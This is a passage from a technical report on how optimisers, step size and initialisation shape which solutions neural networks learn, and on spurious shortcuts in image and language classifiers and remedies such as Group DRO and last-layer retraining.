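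The fully connected network and the transformer responded differently to more data. With 80,000 examples, the fully connected network could learn strings of up to 22 bits. The transformer, given the same 10,000 training steps, reached only 50.6% training accuracy on 18-bit strings, about the same as guessing. With 100,000 steps, it reached 100% on both the training examples and new ones. The transformer could learn the rule, but the greater variety of examples had slowed it down.

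When some of the labels were wrong, the transformers were better at finding the underlying rule, while the fully connected networks often memorised the errors. But the transformers had more trouble with long strings.

In another experiment, each input contained one strong feature that always matched the label and five weak features that could serve as shortcuts. The weak features were short parities that each matched the label 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote among them would be right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both architectures reached about 99.9% accuracy, but they struggled to use the strong feature once it had 10 or more bits. When the weak features had only two bits each, the difficulty began at 14 bits. The networks had presumably memorised the examples that the weak features got wrong.

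Training on new examples at every step, which makes memorisation impossible, improved the fully connected network. The transformer often did worse, and it did not learn the strong feature at all when that feature was very complex.

These differences aren't due to architecture alone. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected network at the same width setting, and Paren trained it with a different learning rate and more explicit regularisation. Because Paren trained all the networks with gradients, the results show how each architecture behaves during training, but not the volumes of the functions involved.

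### Two routes to the same shortcut

Volume and gradient descent can favour the same unintended solution. In the earlier regression example, the weights had to satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 5. The designers wanted (0, 5), but gradient descent from zero reached (2, 1). Suppose guess-and-check draws each weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keeps only pairs that fit almost exactly. Along the line of solutions, the pairs it keeps follow a bell curve centred on (2, 1), also with standard deviation 1. The intended solution is about 4.5 standard deviations from that centre, so pairs near it are about 22,000 times less common than pairs near (2, 1).

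Both methods favour the large feature because a network can use it to fit the data with smaller weights. Gradient descent always ends at the centre, while guess-and-check ends at various points around it. Replacing gradient descent with guess-and-check would make the result less predictable but would very rarely produce the intended rule.

In other cases, gradient descent makes a larger difference. In a very wide matrix factorisation, low-rank solutions are rare among random guesses, but gradient descent finds them. In LeNet, it finds solutions with wider margins than random guessing does. How much it adds depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the amount of data, so no single percentage describes its contribution.

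Most of the experiments on volume also provide little evidence about shortcuts, because they test networks on data similar to the training data. The location rule for stars and moons would get a perfect score on such a test, so even if nearly all the settings that fit the training images passed it, most of them might still compute the location rule. Pakman and colleagues make the related point that whether a solution generalises depends on the new data as well as the training set.

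The two explanations suggest different remedies. If most parameter settings that fit the data implement the shortcut, a different optimiser would have to find rare solutions reliably, so it may be easier to change the architecture or add examples that the shortcut gets wrong. If the intended rule is common among those settings but gradient descent tends to miss it, changing the optimiser or the starting weights could be enough.

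## How the optimiser, the step size and the starting point change the solution

In the regression example with the convex loss (2w₁ + w₂ − 5)², gradient descent from zero reaches (2, 1) with any step size that lets it converge. When the weights are written as squares, the step size affects the result. If both weights start at 1, a very small step size leads to about (1.82, 1.35), as shown earlier, but a step size of 0.04 leads to about (0.54, 3.92), where most of the output comes from the small feature. This happens because gradient descent can't settle at a steep minimum when its steps are large.

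### Why large steps rule out steep minima

Near a minimum, the loss along one direction looks like ½ax², where x is the distance from the minimum and a is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. The slope at x is ax, so one step of size h gives

new x = (1 − ha) · old x

In a direction with constant positive curvature a, each gradient descent step with step size h multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ha. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so a must be below 2/h. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* with a loss whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in another. With a step size of 0.09, each step multiplies the distance in the steep direction by −0.8, so training jumps from side to side but still converges. With a step size of 0.11, the factor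 is −1.2, so each jump is 20% longer than the last and training diverges.

The sharpness at a point is the largest curvature in any direction. Gradient descent with step size h can't settle at a minimum whose sharpness is above 2/h, so a step size of 0.1 rules out minima sharper than 20.

In the convex example, every solution has a sharpness of 10, so gradient descent can converge to any of them if the step size is below 0.2 and to none if it is larger. The step size therefore can't favour one solution over another. With squared weights, the sharpness of a solution is 32w₁ + 8w₂, which is 80 at (2.5, 0), 72 at (2, 1) and 40 at the intended (0, 5). A step size of 0.04 limits the sharpness to 50, which excludes every solution with w₁ above 0.625. The run with this step size keeps overshooting the curve of solutions from side to side while drifting along it towards flatter solutions, and it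 settles where the sharpness is just under 50.

The large step size helps here only because the designers wanted the network to use the small feature. If they had wanted it to use the large feature, the same step size would have moved training away from the intended rule.

### Training at the edge of stability

When neural networks are trained with step size h, their sharpness tends to rise towards the limit of 2/h, even if it starts well below it. Cohen and colleagues observed this in networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient from all the training examples. In one run with a step size of 0.01, the sharpness rose until it reached the limit of 200. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked.

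Training recovered from the spike. The loss went up and down over short periods but kept falling over longer ones, while the sharpness stayed at 200 or just above it. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again until it reached the new limit of 300.

The limit is hard to avoid in practice. When one standard image network was trained with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so keeping it below the limit throughout training would take a step size under 0.0009. Cohen and colleagues consider training with such small steps unreasonably slow. They don't know why the sharpness rises, and they don't claim that the rise affects performance on new data.

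In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function that behaves in the same way and used it to explain why training ends with a sharpness just below 2/h. In a 2026 paper described in the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*, Lawrence Wang and Stephen Roberts argue that training moves to flatter regions because the steepest directions rotate during these unstable periods.

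SGD adds another restriction, because a minimum can have low curvature on average but high curvature for some batches. Suppose two training examples have their lowest loss at the same point, with curvatures of 30 and 2. The average curvature is 16, so full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 converges. But if SGD alternates between the two examples, its steps multiply the distance from the minimum by −2 and 0.8. Each pair of steps makes the distance 1.6 times as large, so SGD leaves this minimum.

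The stability of SGD depends on batch sharpness, the curvature of a batch's loss in the direction of that batch's gradient. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) proves that SGD becomes unstable when batch sharpness is slightly above 2/h, even if the sharpness of the full loss is below it. But the full-batch sharpness SGD reaches can be only slightly lower than that of full-batch gradient descent. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), with a limit of 200, it levelled off at about 200 for SGD with batches of 100 examples and about 208 for full-batch gradient descent. With batches of 2,000 there was almost no difference.

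### Whether flat minima generalise better

Many researchers have argued that flat minima do better on new data, an idea that goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. One argument is that a flat minimum takes less information to describe, because rounding its parameters hardly changes the loss. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) compares flatness to a wide margin. If every training example is still classified correctly after small changes to the parameters, the decision boundary is probably not very close to any of the examples.

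*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that common measures of flatness can't support this claim as it stands. In the earlier example of a network with two weights in a row and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², the sharpness at a solution is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). Both settings compute the same function, so they do equally well on any new data.

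The same rescaling works in ReLU networks, and Dinh and colleagues prove that it can make almost any minimum arbitrarily sharp. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't distinguish the minima they consider either. The rescaled copies of each solution extend without limit, so the volume is always infinite.

However, rescaling can't change the lowest sharpness among all the parameter settings that compute a given function. In the two-weight network that minimum is 4, so a step size above 0.5 rules out the function. In the squared-weights network, a solution's sharpness depends only on the function it computes, which is why the step size could affect the choice between features. The stability limit can therefore exclude some functions, but not necessarily the bad ones.

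Experimental results are mixed on whether flatter minima generalise better. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that sharpness measures that account for rescaling correlate well with performance on new data. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) cites algorithms that seek flat minima and find good solutions. However, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that networks trained with explicit regularisation often ended in sharper minima but generalised better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that flatness can't explain why deep learning needs large data sets, and suggests that flat minima may generalise poorly when data are scarce.

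Out-of-distribution tests are the most relevant comparison for shortcuts. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that flatness may fail to predict performance on these tests or may even be associated with worse performance. This makes sense if a shortcut can be flatter than the intended rule, as it would be in the squared-weights example if the designers had wanted the large feature.

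### Starting from a bad place

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) tested whether SGD finds good solutions from any starting point. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels in each copy and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network to fit these labels, then used its parameters as the starting point for ordinary training with the correct labels.

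The table shows test accuracy for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Momentum means each update keeps part of the previous ones, and data augmentation means randomly cropping and flipping the training images.

| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Prepared start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
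| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Training accuracy was essentially 100% in every case. From the prepared start, plain SGD moved the parameters a relative distance of only about 0.2, compared with 0.95 from a random start, and ended at a solution that fitted the correct labels but generalised badly. With all three additions, it moved them about 12.

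SGD's implicit bias was therefore too weak to overcome a bad starting point, while explicit regularisation or momentum mostly corrected for it. These bad minima are a case of overfitting, so they don't explain shortcuts. The starting point also wouldn't arise by accident, and Liu and colleagues note that ordinary random starts usually lead to networks that generalise about equally well.

### When training forgets where it started

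An ordinary starting point matters only if its effects survive training. In the convex regression example, gradient descent never erases them, which is why the lucky start at (−2, 4) led to the intended solution, (0, 5).

Weight decay gradually removes the effect of the starting point. If each step also shrinks the weights by a fraction hλ, where h is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay, even the part of the weights at right angles to the data shrinks. Once λ times the sum of the step sizes reaches 3, only about 5% of that part remains. With weak decay, the weights end up near (2, 1) even from a lucky starting point.

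Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how much the scale of the starting weights affects the final test accuracy of image networks trained on CIFAR-10. They varied that scale by a factor of 25. With a nine-layer network, batches of 128 and a small step size of 0.001, SGD fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 made almost no difference.

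Under the same conditions, accuracy varied by only 4.3 points with Adam and 4.0 with Muon, two optimisers described below. Other settings also made SGD less sensitive to its starting point. A step size of 0.01 with strong weight decay cut the variation to 0.3 points. A standard, well-tuned recipe, with a step size of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, removed it entirely and reached 94.2% accuracy.

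To explain these results, Das and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on quantities that build up over training. For weight decay, the quantity is λ times the sum of the step sizes, as in the regression example. For SGD noise, it is the sum of the squared step sizes divided by the batch size. Steps ten times larger would therefore make forgetting from SGD noise a hundred times faster, which helps explain why a larger step size worked when longer training didn't.

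The study varied only the scale of the starting weights, so it doesn't rule out other lasting effects of the starting point. Even if training removes the starting point's influence, the network can still learn a shortcut, and will then do so more consistently.

### Optimisers that even out the updates

Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients have been, so parameters with small gradients can move about as fast as those with large ones. In its simplest form, called signGD, each parameter moves by the same amount and the gradient's sign determines only the direction. In the convex regression example, signGD increases both weights equally from zero and ends at (5/3, 5/3) if the steps are small. The small feature then supplies a third of the output, compared with a fifth under gradient descent.

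Muon applies a similar idea to whole weight matrices. Engineers have adopted it because it trains networks quickly, and DeepSeek used it for the language model DeepSeek-V4. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, examine how it affects the solution. At each step, Muon adds the new gradient of a weight matrix W to a fraction of the previous total, giving a matrix G. Any such matrix can be written as G = USVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and S contains their strengths. Muon leaves out the strengths:

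new W = old W − h · UVᵀ

All directions present in G therefore get equally large updates. Computing U and V exactly would be too slow for large networks, so Muon approximates their product. Dragutinović and colleagues base their theory on spectral gradient descent, a simpler version of Muon that uses the exact product and no momentum.

The earlier two-layer linear network, with components of strength 4 and 1, shows what this changes. Gradient descent had learned the strong component almost completely when it had learned only 5% of the weak one. Under spectral gradient descent from a tiny start, the learned part of a component with strength s at time t is

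the smaller of t² and s

At time 1, both components have reached 1, which completes the weak one. The strong one is complete at time 2. Spectral gradient descent avoids the saddles that make gradient descent learn in stages, so it trains faster but does not learn the dominant component first.

### A pixel that can help or hurt

Dragutinović and colleagues tested the effect on handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to each training image, in a position that depended on the digit, so that either the shape or the pixel was enough to identify the digit. They then tested a small convolutional network on images without the pixel, and on images with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

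The network trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than the one trained with Muon. At the end of training, when the shape and the pixel disagreed, the SGD network still followed the shape more often, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Both networks had learned both features, so the optimiser changed which one had more influence.

When the pixel was dim, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough. The same pattern appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel and the test images had it in the wrong place.

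Vasudeva and colleagues found that SGD's preference for simple features was harmful. In one experiment, both the handwritten digit and a coloured patch in the corner of each training image gave the label. When they switched the colours in the test images, a network trained with SGD scored 66.6% and one trained with Adam scored 86%. They also proved that, on a simplified task where the best boundary is bent, gradient descent learns a straight boundary while signGD learns a bent one.

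The two sets of results are compatible, because the better optimiser depends on which feature is stronger. The table shows how much of what each optimiser has learned comes from the intended feature. Its values come from the formulas for the linear network, with gradient descent stopped at time 2 and spectral gradient descent at time 1.

| Strength of intended feature | Strength of shortcut | Gradient descent | Spectral gradient descent |
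|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 99% | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 1% | 50% |

The dim pixel resembles the first row, and the bright pixel resembles the second. Vasudeva and colleagues chose tasks in which the shortcut was the simpler feature, so their tasks also resemble the second row. They acknowledge that a preference for simple features can help in other settings.

Their results on standard benchmarks were less clear-cut. On the bird photographs discussed earlier, worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with Adam and 72.0% with SGD, and on the celebrity portraits it was 68.2% and 67.6%. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. On online comments, Adam reached 69.6% and SGD 43.7%, but SGD's average accuracy was also more than ten points lower. Some of the worst-group gap may exist because SGD trains language models poorly.

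### Learning a shared rule

Learning components one at a time can also help a network learn the structure that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues built a linear network with seven input domains and seven output domains, a toy version of a system that handles text, images and sound. Each input domain had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the task was always to turn a number into its matching output vector. Each domain had its own input or output layer, but all shared one hidden layer.

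Training covered 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output domains. SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted these perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave the right outputs for the other 35, while the one trained with spectral gradient descent didn't, because it had memorised the training pairings separately.

A representation that serves every pairing receives gradient updates from all of them, so under gradient descent it grows faster than representations that serve only a few. Spectral gradient descent removes this advantage by making the updates to all representations equally large. The hidden layer trained with SGD had a rank of about 4, which is all the task needs, while the layer trained with spectral gradient descent had a much higher effective rank.

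The evidence from transformers is weaker. In one task, a small transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. Trained with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, but trained with Muon or Adam, it could not. But SGD also failed with the usual classification loss, with normalised layers, or with the fully connected layers that most transformers have. All of these experiments were small, so they don't show whether Muon makes large language models more likely to memorise.

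### Choosing an optimiser for its solutions

The optimiser L-BFGS estimates the curvature of the loss from recent changes in the gradient, which lets it take long steps in flat directions and short ones in steep directions. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) compared L-BFGS with SGD on four small networks trained on handwritten digits, using 75 random starts for each optimiser. L-BFGS reached much lower training losses, in deeper minima with higher barriers between them. These solutions did worse on test images than SGD's, unless the researchers stopped training when the test loss was lowest.

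A lower training loss was therefore no advantage. But the experiment doesn't show that using curvature caused the overfitting, because while SGD used batches of 64, L-BFGS computed each gradient from all the training images. It also searched for the best step size at every step, so it had no fixed limit of 2/h to keep it out of sharp minima.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should choose and design optimisers for the solutions they lead to, as well as for their speed. In one of their examples, a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits two classes at a time forgot the earlier classes much more sharply with Adam than with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes into account how changing one weight affects the gradients of others.

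They say that in convex problems, unlike in neural networks, the optimiser affects only the speed of training. This is true when a convex loss has a single minimum, but not when it has many. In the regression example, gradient descent and signGD give different results. Non-convexity lets the optimiser affect the result in further ways, such as through the step size in the squared-weights example.

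Also, an optimiser can favour the intended rule only if that rule differs from the shortcut in a way the optimiser responds to, such as strength or sharpness. In the experiment with the added pixel, engineers would have needed to know the pixel's brightness to choose between SGD and Muon. But if they had noticed the pixel, they could have removed it from the images.

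## Shortcuts in trained image and text models, and attempts to remove them

In the experiment with an added pixel, the researchers knew about the shortcut because they had put it there. Researchers usually don't know which shortcuts a data set contains, and testing on similar data won't expose them. They have found shortcuts mainly by testing networks on data from a different source, or by building examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

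### Recognising the hospital

The pneumonia classifier from the start of this report comes from *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

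Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in scans from Mount Sinai and NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on new scans from those two sources combined, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random scan with pneumonia a higher score than a random scan without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

Its AUC was also lower on each familiar source alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The combined figure can be higher than both because roughly three quarters of the pairs used to calculate it match a scan with pneumonia from Mount Sinai against one without pneumonia from NIH. The model can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ranked scans by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861.

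To isolate this effect, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each source. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were split between the sources.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new scans from both | AUC on scans from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

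As the difference between the rates grew, the network did better on familiar hospitals and worse on the unfamiliar one. An engineer who tested only on familiar hospitals would have picked the network that did worst on the unfamiliar one.

The study can't show which part of the image the pneumonia classifier used to recognise the hospital. The evidence about the metal token comes from a second network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the source of each scan. It was right for more than 99.9% of the scans from NIH and Mount Sinai. Covering the token probably wouldn't have prevented this, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH scan were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

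Training at a single hospital doesn't rule out the problem either. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency scans without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The results for Indiana are imprecise because only 39 of its scans showed pneumonia.

### Animals and their backgrounds

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network to identify species in pictures from camera traps at ten sites in the American Southwest. Camera traps are fixed cameras that passing animals set off. Each one always photographs the same scene, so a network can learn which species tend to appear against which background. The network misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from those ten sites and 41.04% of pictures from nine other sites in the region. The mix of species was similar in both tests, so it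 probably doesn't explain the difference.

The background is only part of the explanation. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to show little more than the animal, error rates fell but were still much higher at new sites (19.56%) than at familiar ones (8.14%). The sites also differed in lighting and type of camera, so the test shows that much of what the network learned was specific to the training sites, but does not identify what that was. Using four times as many pictures from each site raised accuracy on cropped animals at new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

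Other researchers sometimes cite this paper as evidence that networks recognise cows by the grass around them. Its only evidence about cows is a three-photograph illustration, in which a commercial image tagger labelled a cow correctly in a pasture but not on a beach. The camera-trap data are still in use, for example in *WildIng* (2026), which tests how well models recognise wildlife in different regions.

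Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the Waterbirds benchmark in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study the effect of the background alone. They combined photographs of birds with new backgrounds. Of the 4,795 training images, 95% show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land.

They used a 50-layer network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After further training on Waterbirds, it correctly classified every training image and 97.3% of new images with the same mix of groups, but only 60.0% of new images in the worst group. Since it had fitted all the training images in that group, it must have memorised many of the exceptions, as the linear model with noise did earlier.

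Waterbirds measures reliance on a shortcut the researchers chose. A network could score well in all four groups and still depend on another shortcut, such as a trace left by image editing.

### Sentences that share their words

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were answering "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. This rule gives the right answer for "The tired judge slept" and "The judge slept", but the wrong one for "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".

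Training encourages the rule because it fits most of the relevant examples. In MNLI, a standard training set with 392,702 sentence pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that supported the rule and only 261 that contradicted it. A model could get 133 of those exceptions right with another shortcut, answering "contradicts" when only the first sentence contains a negation.

They built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. It covers word overlap and two narrower rules, one for unbroken sequences of words and one for complete grammatical units. Each rule gives the right answer for half of its pairs.

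Four models trained on MNLI did almost perfectly on the first half of HANS but mostly scored below 10% on the second half, where guessing would give 50%. One of them, an early transformer language model called BERT, scored about 84% on ordinary MNLI test pairs but 0% on HANS pairs that swapped the subject and the object. People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but they did equally well on both halves.

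These scores don't show whether the architecture or the training data caused the failure. McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the data, because earlier work had found that BERT did well on a grammar task that requires telling subjects from objects. BERT probably had the information it needed, but training on MNLI did little to make BERT use it.

Retraining supports this explanation. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, an addition about 8% of the size of MNLI, most of the models did very well on HANS. To check whether the models had only memorised the templates, the researchers left some of them out of training. BERT handled several of the missing templates, but scored 0% on pairs whose first sentence was passive and implied the second. The added data still included many pairs whose passive first sentence didn't imply the second, so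 BERT had probably replaced one shortcut with another.

### What scale has changed

Newer models learn from far more images and text, which should include more exceptions to any shortcut. Vision-language models, for instance, learn to match pictures with text, so they can classify a picture by comparing it with a description of each class, without further training on the task.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tests such models on two benchmarks and reaches the conclusion in its title. One benchmark is the set of celebrity portraits discussed earlier. In the other, UrbanCars, the task is to classify cars as urban or country. The background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can each suggest the wrong answer, so a model that ignores only one of them can still fail.

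*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identifies 124 spurious patterns in realistic questions about images and finds that even the best of 15 large vision-language models often relied on them. An improvement on these patterns came with lower overall performance. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

These results are compatible with scale helping but not solving the problem. In related work, Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), compares one network of 181 million parameters with a group of ten networks of 11 million each. All of them were trained on small versions of the ImageNet photographs, starting from different random weights. Yunis then trained a single linear layer on the features of each system to recognise 100 new classes. Accuracy was 25.1% with the large network's features and 29.8%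 with the combined features of the small ones.

The large network had therefore missed useful features that networks from separate training runs had learned. Yunis found a similar pattern in small language models trained on simple stories. A group of them predicted text from a simple-English encyclopedia better than one wider model, although the wider model was slightly better at predicting stories. These experiments measure missing features rather than reliance on a particular shortcut, and the models are tiny by current standards.

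The HANS results from 2019 don't establish how often today's much larger language models use word overlap. BERT was the only one of the four models tested that had first learned from a large body of text, and it did noticeably better than the others on two of the three rules. McCoy and colleagues couldn't rule out that the extra text was the reason.

### Giving the worst group more weight

Engineers can train a network not to use a shortcut they know about. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek and Erion (2020) made a pneumonia classifier insensitive to whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from the front or from the back. The classifier then did better at outside hospitals. This addresses only one known shortcut, and a network can identify the hospital from its scans in many other ways.

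Sagawa and colleagues instead changed what training minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which a small group counts for little. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

ordinary training: minimise the sum of (share of group g × loss of group g)  
Group DRO: minimise the largest loss of any group

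Suppose a shortcut has a loss of 0.1 on the majority and 2 on a 5% minority, while the intended rule has a loss of 0.3 on both. The shortcut has the lower average loss, 0.195 against 0.3, so ordinary training favours it. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group, which is 2 for the shortcut and 0.3 for the intended rule, so it favours the intended rule.

This reasoning fails when a network can memorise its training data, because the loss is then almost zero in every group and both objectives are nearly minimised. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with stronger regularisation, to limit how closely the network fits its training data. The table gives accuracy on new images from the worst group in Waterbirds.

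| Limit on fitting | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty on squared weights | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Penalty 10,000 times as strong | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Stopping early | 6.7% | 86.0% |

With the standard penalty, Group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made no difference on the celebrity portraits, where both methods scored 41.1%. The stronger limits helped Group DRO and badly hurt ordinary training. When a network can't fit every training image, ordinary training leaves the errors in the minority group because those images count for so little in the average. Under the strong penalty, ordinary training fitted only 35.7% of the training images in the worst group, while Group DRO fitted 97.5%.

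Group DRO requires a group label for every training image, so someone has to identify the shortcut and label the whole training set for it.

### Learning from early errors

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) avoid most of this labelling by using the order in which networks learn. They train a first network for a limited time and collect the training images it gets wrong. If it has learned mainly the shortcut by then, these images should include most of the exceptions. They then train a second network on the full data set, with each of those images repeated many times.

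On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%. The group labels, which were not used in training, show what the first network got wrong.

| Group | Share of training images | Share of early errors | Test accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 1% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 53% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 27% | 73.3% |
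| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 19% | 72.6% |

The early errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. But more than half of the errors were waterbirds on water, for which the background predicts the correct label. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happened because waterbirds were less common than landbirds. Removing the waterbirds on water from the repeated set cut worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so the method works partly by correcting for rare labels, not only by finding exceptions to the shortcut.

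The method still depends on knowing the shortcut. On Waterbirds it worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and less well outside that range. To choose such settings, Liu and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, the final worst-group accuracy was 62.5%, lower than with well-tuned ordinary training. The labelled set can be small, however, as the method still reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy with 119 validation images.

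Neither Group DRO nor repeating the images a model got wrong early in training can help if the shortcut gives the right label for every training image, because there are no exceptions to give more weight.

### Retraining the last layer

A standard image classifier ends with a linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether shortcuts come from the features or from the weights in this last layer. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images, then tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds images and on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

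| Training images with a matching background | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without mismatched backgrounds could classify the birds correctly once the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for an image was close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. If a waterbird contributes +2 towards "waterbird" and a land background contributes −3, the total is −1 and the network outputs "landbird". On a grey background, the total is +2 and the output is correct. Halving the weight on the background would also correct the error, because 2 − 1.5 is positive.

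Kirichenko and colleagues keep the trained features, discard the last layer and train a new one on a small set with equal numbers from each group. This works better with images held out from the original training, presumably because the network has already memorised the exceptions it trained on. The table compares the remedies, using figures they collected.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Celebrity portraits, worst group | Use of group labels |
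|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | None |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | Choosing settings |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | All training images |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | Training the last layer and choosing settings |

As with the celebrity portraits, the baseline varies between papers. In three of them, ordinary training reached 60.0%, 72.6% and 74.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. All three remedies also lowered average accuracy by about four or five points. The average gives most weight to images with matching backgrounds, where the shortcut helps.

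Ordinary training on a random subset with equally sized groups, a much cruder method, did almost as well, reaching 89.1% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. Such a subset has only 224 images, because the smallest of the four groups has 56. Including the other 4,571 images in training had strengthened the shortcut more than it had improved recognition of the rare group.

Last-layer retraining works only if the network has already learned the intended feature. The networks in these comparisons were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned many features of birds before they were trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with the digit as the shortcut and the harder image below it as the intended feature.

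When the digit always matched the label, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. Training a new last layer could still recover the intended feature well if the lower image was a more difficult digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. When the digit did not match the label in 1% of the training images, training a new last layer recovered all three features almost as well as if the digits had never been there.

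This helps explain why retraining can work even though, as shown earlier, an easy feature can suppress a harder one. Of the cases here, retraining failed only on Shah and colleagues' images of digits and vehicles, where the shortcut predicted every training label. When the shortcut had a few exceptions, or the two features were closer in difficulty, the network learned the intended feature but gave it too little weight. A poor score on the minority group doesn't show whether the network failed to learn the intended feature or just underused it, but retraining the last layer often does.

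According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Izmailov and colleagues later found that the features from ordinary training were about as good as those from Group DRO. Much of Group DRO's benefit may therefore come from how the network weights its features. Another follow-up, by Qiu and colleagues, does without a group-balanced set by retraining the last layer on held-out images and giving more weight to those with a high loss.

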